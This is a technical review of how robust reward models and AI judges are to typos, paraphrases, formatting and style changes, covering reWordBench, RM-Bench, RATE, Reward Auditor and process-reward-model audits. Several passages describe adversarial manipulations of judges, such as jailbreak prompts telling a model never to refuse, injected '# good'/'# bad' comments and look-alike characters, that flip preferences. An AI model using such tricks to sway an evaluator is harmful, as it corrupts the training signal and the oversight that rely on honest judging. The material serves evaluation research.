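Wu and colleagues minify code with a tool that shortens variable names and removes spaces. The program still works, but it can contain lines like "B=[A for A in A if isinstance(A,int)]". A user who has to maintain this code has good reason to score it lower, but a judge of correctness doesn't. Both should still prefer a minified program that works to one with a bug.

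Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of each answer. A judge can reasonably deduct a little for an answer that looks this odd, but the deduction need not be the same for both answers. If the user asked for output that another program can read, the marks could ruin a correct answer but make no difference to one that was already unusable.

A French answer to an English question is usually worse than an English one, even if every fact is right. But if a good translator puts both the question and the answer into French, the answer is no worse, and a judge that scores it lower is making an error.

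A longer answer with the same facts may help a beginner and annoy an expert, so a higher or lower score can be fair. Letting length make up for a mistake is harder to defend. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) gives three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

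Most of these difficulties matter less in a drop-rate test, because the experimenter alters only the prompt. A judge of overall quality must ignore the form of the prompt, but it should lower the score if typos in the prompt lead the tested model to write sloppy, padded or French answers, because those answers are worse.

### Two tests of discrimination

One way for a judge to be unaffected by typos in the prompt is to pay little attention to the prompt at all. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions that can detect this. It pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The judge should pass two checks:

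- *Response consistency*: next to the RAM question, "Random Access Memory" scores higher than "Read-Only Memory".
- *Instruction consistency*: "Random Access Memory" scores higher next to the RAM question than next to the ROM question.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on four kinds of data: question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The models averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the authors, voting on 100 examples, scored 82.8% and 81.7%. The same reward models still ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so they had learned something about good answers in general but little about which answer fits which question.

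The low instruction consistency partly results from the training objective, which does not constrain comparisons between prompts. That doesn't explain the 53.6%, because response consistency compares two answers to one prompt. These are small models from 2023, but *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a similar weakness in stronger models on reasoning problems, where they rewarded solutions more for internal coherence than for addressing the question. A judge with this weakness could do very well on a test of typos in prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a simple check that would reveal it. They score answers next to the wrong prompts and measure how far the scores fall.

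RM-Bench (ICLR 2025) tests whether judges notice errors when style favours the incorrect answer. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is classed as easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

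A judge that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three settings. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, shows how far four judges were from this in 2024.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 |
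| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than chance in the hard setting. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias, preferring plainer answers to polished ones. This did not make it better at spotting errors, as its normal accuracy was lower than the Skywork model's.

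Newer models, including Skywork's from 2025, have largely solved RM-Bench. Its normal setting also isn't perfectly matched for style, since the detailed wrong answers in the chat section are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones. Even perfect accuracy on the benchmark doesn't show that a model's scores stay the same when only style changes, although later audits have used RM-Bench data to examine changes in the scores themselves.

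### Rewrites that change too much

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make the plain versions, then summarise those to make the concise ones. A summary can leave out a useful step, or even the planted error. Any test that uses a language model to change one feature of a text risks changing others too, and *RATE* examines this problem.

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how much an attribute of an answer, such as length or sentiment, affects its score. Comparing average scores for long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long ones may also be better informed. Asking a language model to change only the length works better, but the model tends to change other things too. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, regardless of the instruction.

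RATE rewrites each answer twice. Given an answer y that has the attribute, a language model removes the attribute to produce y₀, then rewrites y₀ to restore it, producing y₀₁. RATE estimates the attribute's effect as R(x, y₀₁) − R(x, y₀) instead of the more obvious R(x, y) − R(x, y₀). Because y₀ and y₀₁ have both been through the rewriter, its habitual corrections should be present in both and cancel.

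To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. The misspelled review above is one of these. Its first rewrite no longer began with a vowel, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The single-rewrite method would therefore estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6, so RATE correctly estimates an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate grew less accurate as typos increased, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

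The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, but changing length may not, because lengthening an answer requires new content and shortening it requires choosing what to cut. This matters for the paper's result that reward models' preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. The naive estimates do look much too large, but RATE's estimates for length are less secure than its result for vowels.

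Robustness tests that paraphrase prompts automatically have the same problem. If the original prompts come from real users, the paraphrases may also have better spelling, and the gain from that could hide a loss from the rewording. Comparing each paraphrase with a paraphrase of itself would remove much of this difference. Tests that use a program to insert typos at random don't need this correction.

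### Single scores and pairwise choices

A judge's stability also depends on whether it scores answers one at a time or chooses between two. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) studied this with four models that evaluate text about images and images made from text: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They altered good outputs to produce more than 4,000 test cases, and human annotators separated real errors from harmless changes such as paraphrases. The table shows the range across the four judges for text about images, with the simplest grading instructions.

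| Method | Verdict unaffected by harmless change (higher is better) | Verdict unaffected by real error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 43–50% | 32–44% |
| Pairwise choice | 13–18% | 13–23% |

Single scoring was more stable than pairwise choice under harmless changes but missed more errors. Instructions to score along several named dimensions lowered the share of errors it missed to 25–33%, but also lowered its stability to 26–43%.

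Each judge's single scores stayed the same only 2 to 11 percentage points more often after a harmless change than after a real error. Much of their apparent stability is therefore insensitivity to both kinds of change. However, some of the harmless cases may be borderline, because they came from the same process that was supposed to create errors.

Tripathi and colleagues found a similar contrast with text alone. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, four open models gave them the same score in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairwise comparisons. In another experiment, they had a language model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of those based on single scores. Some of these reversals may be justified, because the rewrite could have improved the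 answer in other ways, which is the problem that RATE addresses.

A judge comparing two nearly equal answers can also change its verdict from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found this with two small GPT models whose separate scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average. But *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that scoring answers one at a time on a coarse scale creates many false ties, and that asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly recovered real differences.

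These results come from prompted judges, which often give different answers the same round number. A classifier reward model also scores each answer on its own, but on a continuous scale where exact ties are rare. Counting unchanged scores would therefore make almost any classifier look unstable. A test of its score invariance has to measure how much the score moves after a surface change, and compare that with how much it moves when the answer actually gets worse.

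## How often rewording changes a reward model's preference

reWordBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how often small changes of wording upset a reward model's ranking of two answers. Most of the reward models they tested lost roughly 12 points of ranking accuracy when a language model paraphrased the texts, 3 to 7 points when about a third to a half of the words contained a typo, and 1 point when the punctuation had extra spaces around it. The much larger losses come mainly from changes that ordinary users would not make.

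### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues apply the 28 transformations to items from RewardBench. For each transformation, they measure the drop in ranking accuracy, in percentage points, over the items it applies to.

Nine *controlled* transformations use fixed templates, for example to add quotation marks or a random Twitter handle, or to put the prompt into a simple cipher. Ten *naturalistic* ones imitate typing errors, faulty speech recognition and clumsy translation. The other nine are *domain-targeted* and apply only to Python code, mathematics or safety prompts.

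The reward models came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were classifiers with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were generative models with 8 or 70 billion. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

The results for two of the classifiers look unreliable. QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked only 70.9% of the clean items correctly and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B only 79.2%, while the other five classifiers scored 87% to 92%. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists their leaderboard ranks as 12th and 4th, ahead of two models that scored 92% here. A mistake in how the two models were run, such as a wrong input format, is a more likely cause than the difference in how reWordBench and the leaderboard average their items, which seems unlikely to explain such a gap. QRM also became more accurate when the texts contained typos,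 and gained 12.9 points when they ended in phrases like "and true is true", which is hard to explain if it was working properly. The averages below therefore leave both models out.

### Typos, punctuation and paraphrases

The table covers the ten naturalistic transformations and punctuation spacing. The averages and ranges come from the published accuracies of the remaining eight reward models, which score about 90% on clean items.

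| Change to the prompt and both responses | Average fall | Range | Fall for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.2 | 1 |
| One word deleted from each text | 1.9 | −0.4 to 3.5 | 3 |
| A letter deleted in 30% of words | 3.4 | −0.6 to 5.9 | 3 |
| A neighbouring key hit in 30% of words | 4.5 | 0.2 to 7.5 | 3 |
| A letter inserted in 30% of words | 4.6 | 1.5 to 7.8 | 3 |
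| A random letter substituted in 30% of words | 6.1 | 2.4 to 10.5 | 4 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped in 50% of words | 7.0 | 3.3 to 11.7 | 4 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 12.1 | 7.9 to 15.6 | 7 |
| Text to speech and back | 13.0 | 9.4 to 19.2 | 12 |
| English to Spanish and back, five times | 15.1 | 12.2 to 20.7 | 15 |
| Look-alike characters | 32.9 | 24.8 to 39.0 | 9 |

These falls in accuracy understate how many preferences changed, because a transformation can also turn a wrong ranking into a right one. If c is the share of pairs that go from right to wrong and d is the share that go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by c − d, but the share of changed preferences is c + d. This is the fall plus 2d, and d can't exceed the share of pairs the model originally ranked wrong.

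Skywork's classifier with 8 billion parameters ranked 90.5% of the clean items correctly and 75.0% of the paraphrased ones, so paraphrasing must have changed its preference on between about 16% and 35% of the pairs. Typos from neighbouring keys lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, which implies a change on between about 4% and 23%. These figures exclude pairs where the gap between the two scores narrowed but the preference stayed the same. The Reward Auditor of Zang and colleagues, covered in the next section, tests for such losses of confidence.

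Some of the changed preferences are probably justified, because random typos can damage one answer more than the other, particularly when the better answer is short. In Wu and colleagues' example of deleted letters, the correct answer "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Dolphin and hark", while the typos in the rejected answer are in less important places.

A bigger limitation for a drop-rate test is that every change in the table alters the prompt and both responses, while a drop-rate test alters only the prompt. The only reWordBench transformations that alter the prompt alone are ciphers, jailbreaks and instructions to ignore part of the text, none of which resembles a typo. Both answers share a typo in the prompt, so it would probably affect their ranking less than separate typos in each answer do, though it could still shift both scores.

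One of the ciphers, Rot-2, moves each letter of the prompt two places forward in the alphabet and includes an explanation of the code, which wrongly gives the shift as 13. Six of the eight models still ranked 60% to 77% of the pairs correctly. Unless they could decode the prompt, they must have judged largely from the responses, which suggests that judges can do moderately well on RewardBench without understanding the question. One model, GRM-Llama3-8B, fell from 91.9% to 19.3%, so it mostly preferred the wrong answer.

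### The boxed answers

In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in LaTeX's \boxed command, while the incorrect solution puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A judge could therefore score 100% on these items by preferring boxed answers, without checking any mathematics.

To measure how much judges rely on these two formats, Wu and colleagues swapped them. In one item, which asks for an angle of a triangle, the swap puts the right answer, 76°, under the heading and the wrong answer, 90°, in the box. The reasoning in both solutions stays the same. A judge that ignored the format would keep its accuracy, while one that relied only on the box would fall to 0%.

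The last column below averages the two accuracies, which gives a judge's expected accuracy if the box were equally likely to contain the right or the wrong answer.

| Judge | Original format | Formats swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3 | 72.7 | 84 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 90.6 | 94 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 94.0 | 94.9 | 94 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) | 97.3 | 82.6 | 90 |
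| GPT-4o (prompted) | 79 | 59 | 69 |

For at least 23% of the mathematics items, the format alone decided whether the Skywork classifier got the ranking right. It still got 73% right when the format favored the wrong response, so it was not relying on format alone. The format seems not to have affected InternLM2, which scored slightly below the Skywork classifier on the original items but about 10 points above it once the effect of format was balanced out. A benchmark in which format correlates with correctness can therefore rank judges in the wrong order as well as overestimate their accuracy.

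The raw scores fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues report that the swap considerably lowers the scores of correct solutions and raises those of incorrect ones, which they attribute to overfitting to the answer formats. Overfitting can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that nobody trained specifically to do well on RewardBench, also lost about 20 points. The preference for boxed answers may come from ordinary training on mathematics, where carefully written solutions often use them.

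In robustness tests, a perturbed prompt can change the layout of the tested model's answers. If a typo in the prompt causes the model to leave its final result unboxed, a judge like the Skywork classifier may score the answer lower even when the result is correct.

### Which reward model comes first

Wu and colleagues found that the best classifier on the clean items was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 transformations. The detailed results suggest that the choice of judge is less arbitrary than this count makes it seem.

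Three of the 18 changes in which model ranks first depend on a tie. GRM-Llama3.2-3B and InternLM2 share first place on the clean Python items with 96.3%, and InternLM2 alone is first after three of the four code transformations. The published accuracies give a total of 18 if GRM counts as the original winner, and 15 otherwise. Some of the other changes involve very small margins. On one set of about 3,000 items, InternLM2 leads by 0.3 points before quotation marks are added to the texts, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B leads by 0.1 points afterward.

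The kind of change matters more than the total. The Skywork 8B classifier stays in first place after each of the five kinds of typo and after a word is deleted, but paraphrasing drops it to fourth, more than 5 points behind InternLM2. Results on clean text can apparently be used to choose the most accurate judge for misspelled text, but not for paraphrases.

Because raw scores can move a lot even when rankings hold, Wu and colleagues call their accuracy results a lower bound on the impact of the models' brittleness. But their charts of the raw scores are a poor guide to the size of these shifts. To put the classifiers on a common scale, they pass most of the scores through the sigmoid function, which shrinks differences between scores far from zero. A fall from 6 to 4 becomes a fall from 0.998 to 0.982, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 becomes a fall from 0.73 to 0.27. The charts therefore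 exaggerate or hide a shift depending on where the arbitrary zero lies.

### How much survives the objections

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations are "somewhat adversarial", and these caused the largest falls in accuracy. One adds "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one, which cut the Skywork 8B classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 22.0%. When "# bad" followed every line of both programs, its accuracy stayed at 92.7%. Another transformation appends each program to the other as code that never runs. Both programs behave as before, but the same classifier's accuracy fell to 14.6%.

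In some of these cases it isn't clear that the judge is wrong. One transformation puts the chosen response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B then fell from 87.0% to 44.1%. A judge could reasonably give a lower score to an answer that repeats text it was told to ignore. The effects of the jailbreak prompts, which instruct the model never to refuse, ranged from small gains to a fall from 90.6% to 8.2% for one generative model. All of these results concern deliberate manipulation and are weak evidence about accidental typos.

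Human readers can't see when letters are replaced with look-alike characters, so the replacement shouldn't change a reward model's preference. But this transformation replaces nearly every letter in the text, which might happen in a badly scanned document but hardly ever in a typed prompt.

A second objection is that some transformations change the meaning. Translating "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into Spanish and back five times produces "It names two animal species that live in the ocean". Speech recognition turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Wu and colleagues used an automatic similarity check for these two methods and word deletion, but gave the paraphrases only "small-scale manual checks". Checking that paraphrases look reasonable is also a weaker test than asking people again which answer is better.

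A transformation that destroys information should reduce even a strong judge's accuracy. GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy as the other judges after back-translation and speech recognition, so much of that loss probably comes from real damage to the text. With look-alike characters, GPT-4o lost 9 points and the others lost 33, so that loss comes mostly from weaknesses in the judges. Paraphrases fall in between, with GPT-4o losing 7 points and the others 12.

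Flawed paraphrases would explain the whole 12-point drop if they removed the difference in quality from 30% of the pairs, assuming a perfectly robust judge that ranks 90% of clean pairs correctly. The judge could only guess on the affected pairs, so its accuracy on them would fall from 90% to 50%, and its overall accuracy would fall by 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. If the paraphrases instead made the worse answer the better one, accuracy on the affected pairs would fall to 10%, and 15% of the pairs would be enough.

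Error rates like these are possible. *FormInv*, a paper on paraphrased mathematics problems, found faulty paraphrases in only 3.1% of the groups in an existing benchmark, but in its own dataset, 47% of one kind of automatic paraphrase had the wrong meaning. Paraphrasing is probably more likely to change the meaning of a mathematical statement than of chat, and reWordBench doesn't paraphrase its mathematics or code items. An error rate near 3% would account for only 1 or 2 of the 12 points. Paraphrasing probably does change many of these judges' preferences, though the published figures somewhat overstate how many.

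Mild, natural changes have a fairly modest effect overall. Extra spaces hardly matter. Typos cause a loss of a few points when roughly one word in three contains one, and the loss should be smaller with more careful typing. Paraphrasing has the only large effect that can't be dismissed as the result of adversarial changes, but that effect is also the hardest to verify.

All of these reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and later classifiers are considerably more accurate on ordinary benchmarks. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reran reWordBench on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, mainly to compare training methods. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that meaning-preserving edits can still flip the preferences of newer models, including one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. However, it searches for edits until the preference flips, so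 it measures the worst case, not how often ordinary rewording flips a preference.

### Process reward models

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, look much more stable under rewording. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, on mathematics. The researchers had GPT-4o alter existing solutions or their questions in four ways that should not affect the score and four that should lower it.

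Each solution gets a score from 0 to 1. For the Qwen model, this is the lowest score of any step, because the model is meant to find the first error. For the Skywork model, it is the score of the last step, because the model estimates the chance of success after each step. The table gives the average change in this score.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
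| More concise steps | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The harmless changes moved scores very little on average, and the standard deviations were also small, between 0.02 and 0.08. The checking may make the models look slightly more stable than they are, because Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand only the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5, and removed the faulty ones. Their filter could therefore remove large changes but not small ones.

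Corrupting solutions affected scores much less consistently. Adding an unjustified assumption to a solution lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average. A small drop may be reasonable, since an assumption such as "a and b are both greater than 20" needn't affect the rest of the argument, but the Qwen model's score fell five times as much on average.

The paper's text and table disagree about solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with most changes near −0.8, while Qwen largely fails to detect it. In the table, however, the average falls slightly for Skywork and more for Qwen. It is therefore unclear which model is worse at this, but on either account at least one of them often gives a high score to a solution to a different problem.

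Removing the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07, so a stable score may be weak evidence that the judge understood the prompt. The small drop isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge can check many steps of a calculation without knowing what the calculation is for.

The 2025 PRMProbe audit, reported in an earlier paper also called *Reward Under Attack*, likewise found that process reward models were generally robust to rephrasing and changes of length, but that many corrupted solutions kept a high score. The paper introduced the same benchmark with eight kinds of change, so it is probably an earlier stage of the same project and not an independent confirmation.

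Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found much less stability in *EST-PRM*, which tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, about half of them with a planted error. They added steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted confident words such as "clearly". Restatements raised the score of the Qwen model, which Tiwari and colleagues also tested, by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Reordering raised the score of Math-Shepherd, an older model, by more than 10% for 32.8% of solutions. Confident words had less effect, raising scores that much for between 2.8% and 13.9% of solutions, depending on the model.

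The two results are compatible because the edits differ. Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording inside steps, while Shihab and colleagues changed the number and order of the steps, which matters if the score is an average. Adding m steps with an average score of s to a solution of k steps with an average of r changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (s − r),

provided the original steps keep their scores. Five steps averaging 0.6 and three easy restatements averaging 0.9 give a new average of 0.71, a rise of 19% for no new mathematics. If the score is the lowest of any step, as in Tiwari and colleagues' tests of the Qwen model, the same addition can't raise it. Part of the instability therefore comes from how the experimenter combines the step scores.

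The 10% threshold is relative to the original score, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts. Many scores were probably low, because half of the solutions had planted errors. Some of the reordered solutions also weren't equivalent to the originals. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements and 1.1% of those with confident words. Broken reasoning could justify a lower score, but not the higher scores that reordering often produced.

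Correlating scores with correctness avoids the threshold problem. For Math-Shepherd, restatements lowered the average score by only 0.027, but the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Neutral filler text lowered it by only 0.012. The average score alone would have suggested that the restatements made almost no difference.

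## Changes in confidence that ranking accuracy does not show

A perturbation can shrink the better response's lead in score without changing ranking accuracy. Reward Auditor, which Zang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures these changes. It also perturbs ordinary prompts while leaving the responses unchanged, which reWordBench hardly does.

### Preference confidence

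Zang and colleagues define *preference confidence* as the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labelled choice:

confidence = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A value above 0.5 means that the reward model ranks the pair correctly. In the invented example below, a perturbation affects two pairs.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, clean | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
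| Pair 1, perturbed | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Pair 2, clean | 0.5 | −2.4 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Pair 2, perturbed | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Accuracy is 100% both before and after the perturbation, but average confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Confidence falls as much for Pair 2 as for Pair 1, even though both of Pair 2's scores rise, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair.

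A reward model's low-confidence verdicts are more likely to be wrong. *CAMEL* (2026) measured a generative reward model's confidence by its margin, meaning how much more probable the model made one verdict than the other. Most correct verdicts had large margins, and most wrong ones had small margins.

The sigmoid of a raw lead is not always an accurate probability, though. *WildReward* (2026) also uses the score difference as a measure of confidence on RM-Bench, but first fits a scale and an offset to half of the data. Reward Auditor applies the sigmoid directly. If a model's scores are widely spread, most of its confidences will be close to 0 or 1, where even large changes in the lead barely affect them. For example, a fall in the lead from 12 to 8 lowers confidence by less than 0.001. Comparing two perturbations on one reward model is therefore safer than comparing two reward models.

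### How Reward Auditor tests for a loss

For each pair, Reward Auditor subtracts the perturbed confidence from the clean confidence. Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation between easy and hard pairs. The *effect size* is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation.

Suppose four pairs lose 0.40, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, and a fifth gains 0.01. The average loss is 0.116, the standard deviation is 0.164 and the effect size is 0.71. But most of the average comes from one pair, so the loss could be due to chance.

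A permutation test estimates how likely that is. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, the labels "clean" and "perturbed" are interchangeable, and each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Five differences allow 32 combinations of signs. Only two of them give an average loss at least as large as the observed one, namely the observed combination and the one where all five differences are losses. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

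With a hundred pairs there are far too many combinations to list, so Reward Auditor flips the signs at random B times. Each time it recalculates the test statistic, which is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. If c of the results are at least as large as the observed one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers makes the test slightly stricter and ensures that p is never zero. The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal distribution, and in this audit they often didn't.

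A tiny loss of confidence can be statistically significant, so the experimenter also sets a margin, m, for how much loss is tolerable. Reward Auditor rejects a reward model only if p is small enough and the loss exceeds m. The paper uses m inconsistently. Its definition applies m to the average loss, but its decision rule applies m to the effect size, which is the average loss divided by its standard deviation. A small average loss can have a large effect size if it is consistent. For example, an average loss of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an effect size of 1, while an average loss of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 has an effect size of only 0.25.

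The last step corrects for running ten tests. A reward model with no weaknesses would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the 0.05 level. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported losses. The standard procedure sorts the ten p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/10, and reports the losses with the k smallest p-values as significant. The version in Reward Auditor relaxes the threshold for perturbations that seem more likely to have a real effect.

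### The audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models, most of them classifiers, on RM-Bench, where the rejected response contains a planted error. Five perturbations change the prompt and five change the style of the responses. The table covers the chat questions. Its medians and counts are calculated from the published effect sizes, where a positive value means a loss of confidence.

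| Change | Applied to | Median effect size | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra quotation marks | Prompt | 0.05 | 2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 0.02 | 3 |
| Typos | Prompt | 0.16 | 11 |
| Random username at the end | Prompt | 0.16 | 12 |
| Random web link at the end | Prompt | 0.20 | 13 |
| Added length | Responses | 0.00 | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 0.08 | 9 |
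| Synonyms | Responses | 0.29 | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 0.45 | 22 |
| Translation with added length and Markdown | Responses | 0.14 | 11 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that restyling the responses is a greater risk than perturbing the prompt. This is true when the prompt is translated or its words are replaced with synonyms, but adding a meaningless username or link to the prompt affected more models than adding length or Markdown to the responses.

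Individual models varied a lot. All the losses of 0.19 or more in the next table are significant.

| Reward model | Typos in the prompt | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.385 | 0.376 | 0.741 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.306 | 0.381 | 0.457 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 0.271 | 0.449 | 0.549 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.260 | 0.199 | 0.515 |
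| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.063 | 0.237 | 0.446 |
| Starling-RM-34B | −0.040 | 0.008 | −0.074 |

The 2025 Skywork series ranks RM-Bench pairs far more accurately than the 2024 series, but confidence falls about as consistently in both of the models here. This may be partly because a more accurate model starts with higher confidence, which has more room to fall.

Four models had no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten perturbations: Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and both versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. This doesn't prove they are stable, because a judge whose clean confidence is near 0.5 has little confidence to lose. Wu and colleagues measured a surprisingly low clean accuracy for the first version of the Gemma model.

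The second version seems to show no significant losses only because of the correction for multiple tests. Four of its effect sizes lie between 0.17 and 0.19. The published changes in accuracy are multiples of 1/129, which implies 129 pairs. With that many pairs, these four losses would have p-values of roughly 0.016 to 0.025, so each would be significant on its own. The standard correction would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.005, or the four smallest all to be at most 0.02, so none of the four is significant after correction.

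Reward Auditor also tests only for losses of confidence, although in a robustness test a rise caused by punctuation is as much a judge error as a fall. When extra quotation marks surrounded requests that a model should refuse, the confidence of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 rose, with an effect size of −1.32. That shift is larger than any loss from a prompt perturbation on the RM-Bench data, but Reward Auditor doesn't report it.

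Losses of confidence were common in chat and safety but rare in mathematics and code, and Zang and colleagues infer that reward models are robust in objective domains. Their results on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, weaken this conclusion. Translating the responses caused a significant loss for 19 of the 26 models on its mathematics questions, compared with 5 on RM-Bench's. Low confidence before perturbation could explain some of the apparent robustness on RM-Bench, since many of these models did poorly on its hard mathematics comparisons even with unperturbed responses.

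### What typos in the prompt do to the judge

The typo result is the most relevant to a drop-rate test because only the prompt changes, not the two responses. The typos are mild, as in "Can you telJ me a very easy to way cean a showerhead?", but confidence in the better response still fell significantly for 11 of the 26 models.

This is evidence of a judge effect, the part of a score drop that comes from showing the judge a different prompt. Let J(a) = R(x, a) − R(x′, a) be the judge effect for answer a, where x is the clean prompt and x′ the perturbed one. The lead of a over b then shrinks by

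[R(x, a) − R(x, b)] − [R(x′, a) − R(x′, b)] = J(a) − J(b).

If the lead changes at all, the judge effect can't be zero for both answers.

Suppose one tested model always gives the better answer, a, and another always gives b, however the prompt is spelled, so both are perfectly robust to typos. If typos shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for a and b, the first model's score will fall further than the second's, or rise less, and the better model will look more fragile. This could have contributed to the results for TREvaL's Llama family, where models with higher scores lost more points, although the audit did not include TREvaL's judge.

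Preference confidence depends only on the difference between J(a) and J(b), so, like ranking accuracy, it does not detect a penalty that applies equally to both responses. A reward model can therefore pass the audit and still be a poor judge for a drop-rate test.

### Whether restyling is a surface change

The largest losses in the audit come from rewritten responses, and rewriting can change the content. RM-Bench is especially vulnerable because its right and wrong answers may differ by only a phrase.

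In one of the paper's examples of synonym substitution, the original response calls flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, a "roast beef dish", while the rewrite says it features roasted pork belly. If the original was the rejected response, the rewrite corrected its planted error, and a good judge should have become less confident that the other response was better.

The example of added length concerns the 23rd day of a month that begins on a Monday. The original correctly says that the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the longer version says Wednesday. The paper may have paired the wrong texts. If the audit data contain similar mismatches, some of the measured losses are correct reactions to a change in quality.

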